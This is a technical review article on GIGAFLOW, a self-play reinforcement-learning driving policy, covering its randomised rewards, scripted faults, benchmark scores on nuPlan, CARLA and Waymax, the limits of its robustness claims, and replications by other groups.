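6. **The weight on speed along the lane.** Drivers with a low weight take wider turns.

Sisask and colleagues also found the intended variety of driving styles when they rebuilt the system.

The collision weight is missing from this list, although it seems the most relevant to safety, possibly because it only matters in close encounters and most recorded scenes contain none. The analysis shows that conditioned drivers differ in lane choice, routes and smoothness, but it does not establish how much more dangerous the careless ones are.

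Reward conditioning also lets developers train in chaotic traffic and then set the reward weights to a cautious style for testing, without retraining. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* credits the technique with closing the gap to unfamiliar traffic, but lists as drawbacks the computing time and the need to find the right range of rewards instead of a single reward.

### Careless drivers

The published reward table allows a rough estimate of how common careless drivers are. In the collision penalty, $\alpha+0.1\lvert v\rvert$, the weight $\alpha$ is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 3, so one driver in ten has a weight below 0.3. In dense traffic, a driver observes 20 others, and the chance that at least one of them is careless in this sense is

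$$1-0.9^{20}\approx 0.88$$

With only five other drivers nearby, the chance that at least one is careless is 41%. Careless drivers are thus a normal part of the traffic, but none of them gains anything from a crash. In a crash at 10 m/s, even a driver with a collision weight of zero loses one point, while a driver with the highest weight loses four.

What the weight does change is how much risk is worth taking. Suppose a driver with two points of reward left can either wait ten seconds, which costs it about 0.066 points through discounting, or push into a gap. If the collision penalty is all that a crash costs, pushing in pays off as long as the probability of a crash is below 0.066 divided by the penalty:

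| Own speed at impact | Careless driver ($\alpha=0$) | Careful driver ($\alpha=3$) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 m/s (walking pace) | 47% | 2.1% |
| 10 m/s (36 km/h) | 6.6% | 1.6% |

If a crash also ends the trip, the driver loses its two remaining points. All four thresholds then fall to between 1% and 3%, and careless drivers behave much more like careful ones.

The speed in the formula is the driver's own. If a driver with zero weight creeps at 1 m/s into the path of a car doing 15 m/s and they collide, the creeping driver loses 0.1 points and the other loses at least 1.5. The faster driver has far more reason to brake, and the slower one can learn to count on that. Reward conditioning comes closer to an adversary than any other feature of GIGAFLOW because it creates drivers that learn to exploit the caution of others. They get better at this as training goes on, but they benefit only if the other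 car brakes in time.

Combinations of weights also produce rarer types of driver. If the weights are drawn independently, one driver in a hundred is in the lowest tenth for both the collision weight and the weight on driving in the right direction. With nearly three million drivers on the road at once, about 29,000 have little incentive to avoid collisions or drive in the right direction.

### Unfamiliar vehicles and unreliable traffic lights

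Drivers can observe how large another vehicle is but not how it handles. The slowest vehicle takes 6 seconds to reach 36 km/h and the quickest takes 2.7 seconds, ignoring the time acceleration takes to build up. A driver may therefore expect the car ahead to clear a junction sooner than it does. Each driver knows the limits of its own vehicle, so the random variation between vehicles trains it to use the vehicle it has and to allow for how others might handle. GIGAFLOW also adds random noise to the vehicles' movements.

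Traffic lights normally make driving easier, because they settle who goes first. GIGAFLOW makes them unreliable in several ways:

- Red lasts 0.3 to 10 seconds, yellow 1.5 to 2.25 seconds and green 1 to 10 seconds, for the typical CARLA light on which the ranges depend.
- A fifth of individual lights are missing.
- A fifth of junctions, or other groups of lights, have none.
- A fifth of episodes have no working lights at all.
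- Of the lights that remain, 5% are always green.

If these draws are independent, only $0.8^3\approx 51\%$ of lights are in place at any time. Two working lights on crossing roads are both green roughly a fifth of the time.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues wanted to increase the number of different traffic situations that their 128 map variants could produce, not to model how often real traffic lights fail. They report that this helped considerably in nuPlan, where the state of the lights comes from sensor recordings and is often wrong.

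None of this changes with how well the network drives. The traffic lights are as unreliable at the end of training as at the start, although they are less dangerous to a network that has learned to check for cross traffic.

### Scripted faults

The developers wanted "an attentive, rational, and defensive driver" that stays safe without the cooperation of others. Varied rewards alone do not produce inattentive drivers, because even a careless driver reacts to a car it can observe if collisions are penalized. The developers therefore added two faults to GIGAFLOW by hand. Up to 5% of drivers occasionally stop receiving information about other vehicles, like a person looking at a phone. Up to 10% occasionally brake hard for a short time, like a person who stops without warning or fails to start when the light turns green.

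Between these spells, the network drives the faulty cars as usual. It receives no signal that a car is faulty, so it cannot prepare for the next spell, whether it is driving that car or one nearby. If both shares were at their upper limits, a driver with 20 neighbours would have a 64% chance of having at least one of the blind type among them and an 88% chance of having at least one of the braking type. Most of these faulty cars would be driving normally at any given moment.

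GIGAFLOW's drivers get no direct reward for keeping their distance, but they may learn to do so because other cars brake suddenly. A driver cannot observe the acceleration of the car ahead, so it can respond only after that car has slowed. If the car ahead brakes hard at 36 km/h and the driver behind brakes equally hard one step later, the gap shrinks by 3 metres. Driving too close then leads to crashes often enough to be worth avoiding.

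Cusumano-Towner and colleagues exclude the faulty drivers' own trajectories from the learning phase. They do not explain why, but the reason follows from how PPO assigns credit. To a driver in a blind spell, a busy road looks empty. If that driver then crashes, the update would make driving ahead on an empty road less likely, and the critic would lower its value estimates for empty roads. Because the network receives the same input during a blind spell as on a road that really is empty, it would become too cautious in both cases.

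Forced braking causes a different error. Suppose the network chooses to accelerate, but the fault makes the vehicle brake and the car behind hits it. PPO would attribute the crash to accelerating, even though the vehicle braked. Recording the braking as the chosen action would not fix this, because PPO compares the new and old probabilities of actions that the policy selected, and the policy did not select the braking.

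The other car's experience stays in the data, including any penalty for failing to avoid the crash, so the other drivers learn to cope with faulty ones. The faults never change, so they do not become more frequent in situations the network handles badly, as an adversary's attacks would.

Some of these crashes are unavoidable, such as when a blind driver hits a car waiting at a red light. An adversary rewarded for crashes would seek out such situations until they dominated training. In GIGAFLOW, they occur only by chance and remain a small part of the experience.

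### How much the randomness contributes

GIGAFLOW's drivers became robust "without an adversary" in the sense that nothing in the system searches for ways to make them crash. But self-play alone did not produce the difficult traffic. People decided that some drivers should be blind, that some should brake at random, and that a third should have little reason to stop at a long red light. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues write that they "do not script scenarios", which is true in the sense that nobody arranges particular encounters.

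The developers ran an ablation, in which they removed features and trained again, with about a third of the full computing budget. Besides the complete system, they tested five reduced versions:

- no noise in the vehicles' movements;
- no random differences in how vehicles handle;
- neither of these;
- no reward conditioning;
- no random reward weights.

A bar chart in the paper shows how many percentage points each version fell short of a perfect score, added up across nuPlan, Waymax and one set of CARLA routes. The paper's text does not discuss these totals.

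Such a comparison can show whether a feature helps on these benchmarks, but it can hardly show why. Without reward conditioning, the traffic loses its variety because the network no longer receives the weights that apply. The developers also can't choose a suitable driving style for the test. Either loss could lower the score. To separate the two effects, one could train two drivers with fixed weights, one among drivers whose weights vary and the other among drivers whose weights are also fixed, and compare their scores.

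The total shortfall also depends on the choice of benchmarks. The fully trained policy falls short by 6.2 points on nuPlan, 0.8 on Waymax and about 1 on the CARLA routes, so nuPlan accounts for more than three quarters of the total. Because nuPlan's cars drive by a formula, a feature that mainly protects against erratic drivers could be valuable but barely affect this total.

Every version in the ablation includes the blind and braking drivers, the unreliable traffic lights and the hidden goals. None replaces the copies with a fixed set of hand-written drivers while keeping the randomness. The ablation therefore cannot establish how much of the robustness comes from drivers learning together and how much from the hazards that the developers added. The experiment in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* suggests that learning together is not enough by itself, but it used different maps, different rewards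 and a smaller training run.

### Pools of earlier drivers

Another way to keep mistakes in the traffic is to keep the drivers who make them. *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2016) used an early version of this method to train drivers to merge, splitting them into two sets. One set stayed fixed while the other learned to drive alongside it, and the two swapped roles once learning had settled.

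Tang (2020), in *Towards Learning Multi-agent Negotiations via Self-Play*, extended this to a growing pool, or "zoo". The test was a 340-metre double merge with up to ten other vehicles, where some cars on the left have to move right and many on the right have to move left. Each learning driver controlled its acceleration, steering and turn signals, and received 100 points for a successful merge, −500 for a collision and −250 for leaving the road.

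The first driver learned among rule-based cars, some of which only kept their lane while others changed lanes when there was a large enough gap. It soon adapted too closely to their behaviour. Tang then replaced some of the rule-based cars with drivers from earlier training, trained a new driver in this mixed traffic, added it to the pool of trained drivers, and repeated the process. The success rate rose from 63% to over 98%. The drivers also learned to give way, overtake and indicate where they were going.

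All learning drivers in the pool pursue the same kind of reward, so nobody gains from a crash here either. Unlike GIGAFLOW, the pool preserves old habits. A driver may still meet a version that had not yet learned to give way, while in GIGAFLOW every car gives way as soon as the network has learned to, unless its reward weights or a fault prevent this. But the pool contains only mistakes that some earlier driver made. In Tang's system, the penalty for a collision is also five times the reward for merging for all drivers, so the pool may hold clumsy drivers but hardly any that are indifferent to crashes. GIGAFLOW gets variety in its drivers from a single network, without storing or running old ones.

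### Asymmetric self-play

Zhang and colleagues, at the self-driving company Waabi and the University of Toronto, went further and did train a policy to cause crashes. They call it the teacher. It controls some of the cars in a scene taken from recorded traffic, while the student controls the rest. The teacher then has to show that the crash was avoidable, by driving the student's cars through the same scene itself. Its reward is

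$$R_T=\underbrace{C_{\text{student}}}_{\text{student's crashes}}-\underbrace{C_{\text{teacher}}}_{\text{teacher's crashes}}+\ \beta\,(I_1+I_2)$$

where $I_1$ and $I_2$ measure how closely the traffic in the two runs resembles the human recording, and $\beta$ sets how much this counts. The student's reward is $R_S=-C_{\text{student}}+\beta I_2$, where $I_2$ belongs to the run in which it took part.

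Apart from realism, the teacher gains one point if a student's car crashes and the teacher's own run is clean. If both runs end in one crash, the points cancel out, so the teacher gains nothing from a crash that nobody could avoid. This scoring addresses the main weakness of plain adversarial training. It also keeps the difficulty matched to the student's ability, because the teacher no longer gains points from a scene the student has mastered.

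The teacher controls every car in its own run, so it could still gain an unfair advantage by having the attacking cars swerve at the student but make room for the teacher. Zhang and colleagues prevent this by recording the attacking cars' actions in one run and repeating them exactly in the other. They also split the teacher into an attacker and a demonstrator, so that the demonstrator has no information that the student lacks.

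When neither the teacher nor the student can improve any further, the student provably fails a sufficiently realistic, solvable scene only if every solution looks much less human than the failure. If the teacher solved scenes in which the student crashes, and drove about as realistically, the student could raise its own reward by copying the teacher, which contradicts the premise that it can't improve. The proof assumes networks that can represent any behaviour and an exact equilibrium, neither of which real training provides.

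In practice, the teacher needs more reward for attacking than the formula provides, because crashes are rare and all-or-nothing, which makes them hard to learn from. Zhang and colleagues therefore assign each attacking car a target, reward it for getting closer to that target, and replace the count of crashes with a smooth measure of collision.

In the reported results, the drivers had significantly fewer collisions than alternatives in both ordinary and unusual traffic, and were similarly realistic. The trained teacher also produced difficult scenes for driving systems not encountered in its training. Systems trained on these scenes reached their goals more often and crashed less than systems trained on real data alone or on scenes from conventional adversarial methods.

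These results support the use of a restrained adversary, but they do not show that GIGAFLOW needs one. Zhang and colleagues' objection to ordinary self-play applies most clearly when all drivers share the same reward, which GIGAFLOW's drivers do not. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues observed that ordinary driving increasingly dominates the data as training progresses, but their filter discarded the largest share of samples, over 90%, early in training rather than late. This is only weak evidence that the traffic stayed instructive, because the filter's threshold depends on the largest surprise in each batch.

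GIGAFLOW covers rare dangers by simulating a very large amount of traffic. In 9,500 years of simulated driving, something that happens to a driver once in ten years still happens about 950 times, and the filter ensures that the network learns from it. A teacher could find the same situation with far less driving if the student handles it badly.

Longer training does not make a behaviour more likely if the random ranges exclude it. No set of weights rewards a GIGAFLOW driver for following another car in order to hit it, and neither fault steers a car towards a target. Zhang and colleagues' teacher practises such attacks from the start of training, as do the attackers in the minimax methods of 2026.

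## What GIGAFLOW's robustness figures measure

A driving policy that is safe among copies of itself can still crash among drivers it has never encountered. GIGAFLOW's best-known figure, 17.5 years of driving between incidents, comes from a test in which one network drove every car. In its nuPlan, CARLA and Waymax tests, hand-written programs drove the other cars. Collisions were far more frequent in those tests, partly because of faults in the benchmarks.

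### One incident every 3 million kilometres

For the self-play test, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues changed the training simulator and gave every driver the same cautious reward weights. They counted any collision or departure from the road as an incident.

| Setting | Training | Self-play test |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles per world | 1–150 | 50 |
| Weight on collisions | 0–3 | 3 |
| Weight on red lights | 0–1 | 1 |
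| Vehicle length | 0.8–7 m | 2–5.5 m |
| Vehicle width | 0.8–3 m | 1.5–2.5 m |
| Noise in the vehicles' movements | Yes | None |
| Traffic lights | Random timing, many missing | CARLA's default system |
| Decisions per second | 3.3 | 15 |
| Road users each driver can observe | 20 | Up to 40 |
| Perceived vehicle size | True size | 10 cm larger on each side |

Most of these changes make the traffic safer. At 72 km/h, the top speed in the test, a car moves 6 metres between decisions at the training frequency but only 1.3 metres at 15 decisions a second. The enlarged vehicles give each driver a hidden safety margin, since a car that seems to be just touching another is still at least 10 cm away. Every collision weight is at its maximum, so the traffic contains none of the careless drivers from training. There are also no pedestrians, since no vehicle is shorter than 2 metres.

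Cusumano-Towner and colleagues do not say whether the blind and braking drivers from training took part. It is very unlikely that these drivers did, because a driver that sometimes cannot see other vehicles would crash much more often than once in 17.5 years.

The two published figures together give the average speed:

$$\frac{3{,}000{,}000\ \text{km}}{17.5\times 8{,}766\ \text{h}}\approx 20\ \text{km/h}$$

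This includes time spent waiting at lights and in queues. It is about the same as the average speed late in training, so the drivers do not seem to have avoided crashes by driving very slowly.

The 17.5 years of driving per incident is a total over many cars in 10-minute episodes. At this speed, the 50 cars in an episode cover about 160 km between them, so one incident per 3 million km means one in more than 18,000 episodes. The text doesn't give the number of incidents behind the average or a margin of error, and it doesn't state whether a crash between two cars counts as one incident or two.

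The result is impressive for a traffic simulator. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues call it, to their knowledge, the first demonstration of long-term robust traffic simulation with independent drivers on a varied city network, whereas CARLA's own traffic regularly jams. But in the abstract they make a broader claim, citing the same number as evidence of the policy's "unprecedented robustness". The test uses copies of one network, which share whatever conventions they developed in training, so it cannot show whether the policy would clash with drivers who follow different ones.

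### The comparison with human crash rates

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues include two human crash rates "for reference": one police-reported crash per 829,000 km in the United States, and one crash per 24,800 km in a study of San Francisco ride-hailing drivers. Taken at face value, GIGAFLOW's drivers go 3.6 times as far between incidents as the average American driver and about 120 times as far as the San Francisco drivers.

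The human figures differ by a factor of 33, so the choice of roads, and presumably the definition of a crash, changes the human figure by more than the gap between GIGAFLOW and the US average.

One difference in definition works against GIGAFLOW. Its figure includes every touch and every wheel off the road, while many minor human crashes never reach the police. The other differences work in its favour:

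- **The other drivers.** A human driver shares the road with strangers, some of them drunk, tired or on the phone. GIGAFLOW's driver shares it with 49 attentive copies of itself.
- **Perception.** The simulator gives each driver the position, speed and size of its neighbours. Human drivers have to work these out by eye, in rain and at night.
- **Reaction time.** A GIGAFLOW driver can change its action every 0.07 seconds, which is much faster than any person can respond.
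- **The vehicle and the road.** The simulated cars do exactly what the driver commands, within fixed limits. They don't skid or have worn brakes.

A fair comparison with human drivers would require putting one GIGAFLOW car in human traffic and counting its crashes per kilometre. The self-play figure doesn't measure this, because in self-play GIGAFLOW drives the other cars too. Human crash rates would also fall if every driver were sober, attentive and cautious.

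### Results among unfamiliar drivers

The three benchmarks come closer to measuring how the policy handles unfamiliar drivers. GIGAFLOW never trained with the programs that control the other cars in these benchmarks, and it beat the best earlier results on all of them.

| Benchmark | Measure | GIGAFLOW | Best rival in the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuPlan Val14, reactive | Score (0–100) | 93.8 | 92.2 |
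| CARLA, public test routes | Score (0–100) | 93 | 90 |
| CARLA, LAV routes | Score (0–100) | 99 | 92 |
| CARLA, Longest6 routes | Score (0–100) | 92 | 83 |
| Waymax | Scenes with a collision | 0.43% | 4.59% |
| Waymax | Scenes in which the car left the road | 0.43% | 1.11% |

**nuPlan.** The closest rivals were Diffusion-ES, which uses a generative model to search for a good trajectory, and PDM-Hybrid, which is mostly rule-based and scored 92.1. GIGAFLOW's lead over PDM-Hybrid comes mainly from progress along the route (93.6 against 90.2) and comfort (96.4 against 94.8). The two are almost level on avoiding at-fault collisions, at 98.4 and 98.1, a difference of three or four scenes out of 1,118. GIGAFLOW's score is therefore evidence that it can drive faster and more smoothly than PDM-Hybrid without crashing more, but not that it is much safer.

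On all three sets of CARLA routes, GIGAFLOW is compared with a hand-written expert driver designed to teach camera-based systems. On Longest6, GIGAFLOW completed 99% of the route on average, compared with the expert's 94%, and lost 7% of its score to infractions, compared with 12%. It hit other vehicles less than half as often as the expert and never got stuck. However, it occasionally hit pedestrians and sometimes drove off the road, which the expert never did in the same runs. On the LAV routes, the expert's score varied by 9 points between runs, so GIGAFLOW's 7-point lead there is weak evidence that it drives better.

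CARLA is also the most similar of the three environments to GIGAFLOW's training environment, because GIGAFLOW trained on distorted versions of eight CARLA maps. The benchmark's routes presumably run through some of the same towns, so the policy may have trained on versions of many of the same roads, although the traffic and the staged emergencies were new to it.

The best rival policy on Waymax was trained by behaviour cloning, which means imitating recorded human drivers. GIGAFLOW had less than a tenth as many collisions. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested GIGAFLOW after applying a software patch that fixes problems with the simulator's IDM cars, but they took the rivals' figures from the original Waymax paper. The patch may have removed some collisions, though it is unlikely to explain a tenfold gap.

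Besides running the benchmarks, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues placed the policy next to a scripted car that either kept a constant speed or did something unexpected. The policy changed lanes when the car cut in, overtook it when it stopped in the road, and briefly entered the oncoming lane to escape an accelerating tailgater. These are the responses one would hope for from a driver used to erratic traffic, but they are illustrations reported without success rates.

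Sisask and colleagues, who rebuilt the approach on a smaller scale, fell short of GIGAFLOW on both CARLA and Waymax.

### The Waymax score

Waymax has no overall score, so Cusumano-Towner and colleagues defined one and reported 99.16% for GIGAFLOW. The formula in their paper cannot produce this number. With $N=44{,}097$ scenes, it reads

$$\text{score}=\underbrace{\min\left(\frac{\sum_s d_s}{\sum_s d_s^{\text{human}}},\,1\right)}_{\text{progress}}\times\underbrace{\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\sum_s C_s\,O_s\right)}_{\text{success}}$$

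Here $d_s$ is the distance the policy drove in scene $s$, and $d_s^{\text{human}}$ is the distance the recorded human drove. $C_s$ is 1 if there was a collision and 0 otherwise, and $O_s$ is 1 if the car left the road and 0 otherwise.

GIGAFLOW drove 106.79% of the human distance in total, so the progress term is capped at 1 and only the success term matters. The product $C_sO_s$ is 1 only in scenes where the car both collided and left the road. Since 0.43% of scenes had a collision, at most 0.43% can have had both. The printed formula therefore gives at least

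$$1-0.0043=99.57\%$$

and if collisions and departures from the road were independent, it would give 99.998%. Under this formula, a driver that crashed in every scene but stayed on the road would score 100%.

The reported figure fits if a scene counts as a failure when either event occurs, so that $\max(C_s,O_s)$ replaces $C_sO_s$. The score must then lie between 99.14%, if no scene had both events, and 99.57%, if they always occurred together. A score of 99.16% implies that about nine scenes had both, although rounding allows anything from two to fifteen. The other drivers' scores confirm this reading. For example, behaviour cloning gets $100-4.59-1.11=94.30\%$, exactly as published. The mistake is therefore almost certainly in the printed formula, not the result.

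The correction affects the comparison with human drivers. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues list the score for recorded human trajectories as at most 99.07%, just below GIGAFLOW's. They subtracted the collision rate of 0.61% and the off-road rate of 0.32%, assuming that no scene had both. If some did, the human score is higher, up to 99.39%, so the data do not show which score is higher. The human "collisions" are also doubtful, because IDM sets the speeds of the surrounding cars. GIGAFLOW would still lead behaviour cloning, which would score only 95.41% even if its collisions and off-road failures overlapped fully.

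The progress term also hides some differences. GIGAFLOW drove 6.8% farther than the human drivers in total, but it averaged 146% of the human distance when each scene counts equally. Scenes in which the human barely moved have a large effect on that average. If the human drove 2 metres and GIGAFLOW drove 10, the ratio is 500%. Because the score caps total progress rather than progress in each scene, extra distance in one scene can make up for getting stuck in another.

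### Who was to blame for the collisions

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues reviewed every collision on nuPlan and Waymax and concluded that the policy could have avoided almost none of them.

| Cause, in their judgement | nuPlan (1,118 scenes) | Waymax (44,097 scenes) |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty start or sensor noise, such as a road user appearing inside the car | 9 | 78 |
| A pedestrian who did not react walked into the car | 4 | |
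| Another vehicle ran a red light | 2 | |
| Unavoidable behaviour of an IDM car, such as swerving into the tested car | | 104 |
| At fault and avoidable | 0 | 5 |
| **Total** | **15** | **187** |

Even the five avoidable collisions had contributing causes, such as perception errors or aggressive IDM cars. In one, the policy was evading a car approaching fast from behind.

Many of these explanations are convincing. No driver can avoid a collision that already exists when the scene begins, and because of the 78 such cases, any policy's collision rate on Waymax must be at least about 0.18%. But the reviewers were judging their own policy. They published videos of the infractions so others can check the verdicts, but the paper describes no independent raters and no written test for what counts as avoidable. They also did not review the rivals' collisions by the same standard. It would be unfair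 to compare the five avoidable collisions with a rival's full count, so comparisons should still use the raw rates in the results table.

nuPlan's scoring rules led to a harsher verdict. The benchmark already tries to exclude collisions that were someone else's fault, and GIGAFLOW's score of 98.4 for avoiding at-fault collisions corresponds to about 18 scenes with a full penalty. The reviewers, who examined 15 collisions, blamed the policy for none. The difference between 18 and 15 may come from averaging over several runs. The disagreement about fault does not, and without the videos it is hard to say whether the rules or the reviewers were right.

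The two collisions with red-light runners also deserve closer analysis, because training with unreliable traffic lights should have prepared the policy for this situation. Some such crashes are unavoidable, but the other driver running a red light does not show that these two were.

On CARLA, the reviewers traced 33% of infractions to gridlock caused by CARLA's own traffic, 20% to pedestrians or cyclists who dart into the road, and 16% to imprecise checks for stop signs and red lights. They attribute the "vast majority" of infractions across the benchmarks to such limitations, but these examples cover only 69% of the CARLA infractions. The text does not explain the rest, or the roughly 190 Waymax scenes in which the car left the road. Incomplete maps probably account for many of the Waymax departures, since the recorded human drivers also left the mapped road in 0.32% of scenes.

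Even on the most favourable reading, the collision rate in Waymax is much higher than in self-play. Each Waymax scene covers less than 100 metres, so all 44,097 together cover at most 4,400 km. Five avoidable collisions in that distance is at least one every 880 km, compared with one incident every 3 million km when the policy drives among copies of itself. The comparison is rough, because the Waymax scenes include many merges, unprotected turns and encounters with cyclists, and the sensor data behind them contain errors. But the rates differ by a factor of more than three thousand, and the difference would be larger if the self-play figure excluded departures from the road.

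nuPlan is too small to add much here. At 14 seconds or less per scene, its 1,118 scenes contain a little over four hours of driving. Observing no avoidable collision in four hours is statistically compatible with a true rate of one every hour and a half. A benchmark of this size can expose a bad driver, but it can't certify a very safe one.

### Were there human drivers in the tests?

In the reported tests, no human controlled the cars around the policy, either live or in replay, although the abstract states that it beat earlier systems "on recorded real-world scenarios, amidst human drivers". Recordings supplied the cars' starting positions in nuPlan and their paths in Waymax, but IDM set their speeds in both. CARLA's traffic was entirely artificial. In WOSAC, where GIGAFLOW scored 0.62 for realism, copies of the policy drove every vehicle.

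IDM traffic still tests generalization, although IDM cars do not negotiate as people do. The cars do not share GIGAFLOW's conventions, so a policy that relied on copies of itself to make room would have had trouble with them. The self-play policies in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* did worse among IDM cars than among copies of themselves, and GIGAFLOW's score of 93.8 suggests that it largely avoided this problem.

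nuPlan also has a non-reactive mode, in which, as *DriveAnchor* (2026) describes it, the other vehicles replay their recorded movements. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues reported only the reactive mode, which they consider more realistic because the traffic responds to the driver. The choice is defensible, but it matters a great deal for the scores. Le Large, Steiner and colleagues (2026), in *Mosaic*, published results for both modes:

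| Driver | Among replayed human traffic | Among IDM traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded human trajectory | 93.5 | 80.3 |
| FlowDrive (learned from human driving) | 91.2 | 85.4 |
| Diffusion Planner (learned from human driving) | 89.9 | 82.4 |
| PDM-Closed (rule-based) | 92.8 | 92.1 |
| GIGAFLOW | Not reported | 93.8 |
| Mosaic (rule-based and learned) | 95.6 | 94.2 |

The recorded human trajectory loses 13 points when IDM takes over the surrounding cars, although the driving is the same. The planners that learned from people lose 6 to 7 points, and PDM-Closed, which uses IDM to choose its own speed, loses less than one. *Who Responds When the Driver Is Gone?* (2026), a paper on understanding passengers' wishes, reports a similar drop for its planner, from 93.0 to 84.1, and attributes it to the difficulty of accounting for other drivers' responses. That may be part of the reason, but the reactive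 mode also seems to penalize human timing itself, since the human trajectory drops further even though its driver handled the real scene without difficulty.

GIGAFLOW's lead over planners trained on human data was therefore measured in formula-driven traffic. It scored 11 points higher than Diffusion Planner there, but nobody has published a comparison of the two in replayed human traffic, where Diffusion Planner scores much higher than it does in formula-driven traffic. GIGAFLOW might do just as well in replayed traffic, or it might lose points for the same reason the human trajectory does among IDM cars.

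GIGAFLOW's CARLA scores measure decisions made with perfect knowledge of the surroundings, so they are not comparable with the scores of systems that drive from camera images. CARLA's standard competition gives a driving system only sensor data, such as camera images, but Cusumano-Towner and colleagues adapted the code to supply the exact positions of all road users and a perfect map. This was reasonable because GIGAFLOW is a planner without a vision system and the hand-written expert used the same information.

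### nuPlan scores in 2026

GIGAFLOW's 93.8 is no longer the highest score on Val14's reactive mode. Le Large and colleagues reported 94.18 for Mosaic, which combines PDM-Closed with a version of FlowDrive. Both planners propose a trajectory at every step. Mosaic rejects any proposal that it predicts would cause an at-fault collision within two seconds, then chooses among the rest using a scoring function modelled on nuPlan's own. If neither proposal passes, the car brakes hard. The check reduced at-fault collisions to 16, from 25 for each planner alone.

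Mosaic scored 0.4 points higher than GIGAFLOW, with the advantage of components built for nuPlan. Among purely learned planners in the same comparison, GIGAFLOW remained well ahead of the next best, FlowDrive, which scored 85.4. *ExecDiffuser* (2026), a later learned planner, improved on Diffusion Planner by 4.7 points, which puts it at about 87.

Small differences between top scores are easy to reproduce but hard to interpret. *When the Score Becomes the Target* (2026), a study of what driving metrics measure, recomputed PDM-Closed's reactive score and got 92.13 against the published 92.12. In the same study, reinforcement learning raised another planner's score and its progress along the route, but also raised its peak jerk, so a higher score can come with a rougher ride. A high score also doesn't always require an elaborate method. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned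 Ones* (2026) reports 90.0 in replayed traffic for a textbook method that lays out a grid of possible trajectories and picks the one with the lowest penalty.

Scores this close to the maximum are also weak evidence of how a planner handles harder traffic. On interPlan, a benchmark of highly interactive and unusual scenes, PDM-Closed falls from 92.1 to 41.2 and Mosaic from 94.2 to 54.1. Le Large and colleagues list no interPlan score for GIGAFLOW and mark it as closed-source, so outside researchers cannot run Apple's policy on newer tests and have to train their own.

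## What other groups found when they repeated the approach

At least four groups trained their own self-play drivers in 2026, with very different results. Sisask and colleagues, at the University of Tartu in Estonia, tested whether GIGAFLOW's method could produce a driver for their own city, but their driver scored far below GIGAFLOW on CARLA. Wu and colleagues, at Applied Intuition, added many hand-programmed hazards and scored slightly higher than GIGAFLOW on nuPlan. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* compared a self-play driver with other planners in eight kinds of traffic. Wang, Rahmani and colleagues, in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, used a self-play method called NOMAD to adapt a driver from Boston to Singapore.

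| Driver | Roads in training | Computing | Do reward weights vary between drivers? | Does it imitate people? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GIGAFLOW | Eight synthetic maps in 128 variants | 8 A100 GPUs for 10 days | Yes | No |
| Sisask and colleagues | Tartu, 436 km of lanes | 1 B200 GPU for 8–10 days per network | Yes | No |
| *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, main policy | Waymo scenes, or nuPlan maps for the nuPlan test | 8 L40S GPUs for 20 hours | No | No |
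| Wu and colleagues, nuPlan driver | nuPlan maps of four cities | 16 A100 GPUs | Yes | No |
| Wang and colleagues | The city the driver moves to | 72 GPU hours (A100) | No | Yes, at the start and as an anchor |

### Open simulators

Most of this work relies on two open simulators. *GPUDrive* (Kazemkhani, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) introduced a simulator that runs on graphics processors and loads scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. Simulated drivers learned within minutes to reach their goals, and training on thousands of scenes took hours. The starting positions and goals come from recorded traffic, but the drivers learn by trial and error rather than by copying the recorded movements.

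In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025) trained drivers on thousands of these scenes to provide traffic for testing other self-driving systems. This traffic must be reliable because a simulated car that crashes needlessly spoils the test. The drivers nearly mastered the whole training set within a day on a single GPU, despite "semi-realistic" limits on their perception and control of their cars. Wang and colleagues report that the drivers reached over 99% of their goals with very few collisions.

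A Waymo scene lasts about nine seconds, so driving through one is much easier than completing one of GIGAFLOW's six-minute trips. The drivers were only partly robust in unfamiliar kinds of scene, but a few minutes of extra training on those scenes brought them close to perfect. This quick improvement suggests that they had lacked practice and that their network was large enough to handle the scenes. However, a car on a real road cannot retrain before each new situation.

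Wu and colleagues measured PufferDrive, a later simulator from an overlapping team, at 745,000 steps a second on one server GPU, compared with 22,000 for GPUDrive in a realistic configuration. They describe PufferDrive as supporting only one type of road user and no traffic lights. The Tartu team added lights and pedestrians, while *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* uses PufferDrive without lights or stop signs.

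Eugene Vinitsky, who co-wrote the GIGAFLOW paper, also co-wrote both simulators, the 2025 study and *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, so that work is not independent of GIGAFLOW. The Tartu and Applied Intuition teams have no authors in common with GIGAFLOW, so their results are a better check on its findings.

### The Tartu drivers on CARLA and Waymax

Each of the Tartu team's training scenes covers a 200-by-200-metre piece of the city. It has 32 vehicles, from bicycles to buses, and a tenth of the vehicles start parked. Up to 48 more stationary vehicles stand near the roadside, and pedestrians cross on fixed paths. Episodes last 20 to 40 seconds.

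In early versions, the drivers took sharp bends at speeds that no real car could manage, so the team limited the tyres' grip and also gave each vehicle a hidden random error of up to 10% in steering and acceleration. Without these errors, the drivers made no meaningful progress in CARLA, because they steered too much or too little. This supports GIGAFLOW's use of vehicles that handle differently from one another, at least for drivers that are moved to another simulator.

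The team trained two networks, each with about 600,000 weights, a tenth of the combined size of GIGAFLOW's policy and critic. One uses max pooling, as GIGAFLOW does, and adds a memory. The other is a Transformer without memory. In about the same computing time, the max-pooling network gathered 630 years of driving experience and the slower Transformer 57 years, compared with GIGAFLOW's 9,500.

| Test | Max pooling | Transformer | GIGAFLOW |
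|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA public test routes, score | 30 | 29 | 93 |
| CARLA LAV routes, score | 27 | 17 | 99 |
| CARLA Longest6 routes, score | 18 | 23 | 92 |
| Share of route completed on the same three sets | 56%, 52%, 36% | 84%, 80%, 67% | 97%, 99%, 99% |
| Waymax, score | 93.6 | 96.4 | 99.2 |

CARLA's score cannot exceed the percentage of the route completed, so the Transformer could have scored at most 84, 80 and 67 even with no infractions. It hit other vehicles and pedestrians about as often as GIGAFLOW did, and lost most of its points by running red lights and stop signs.

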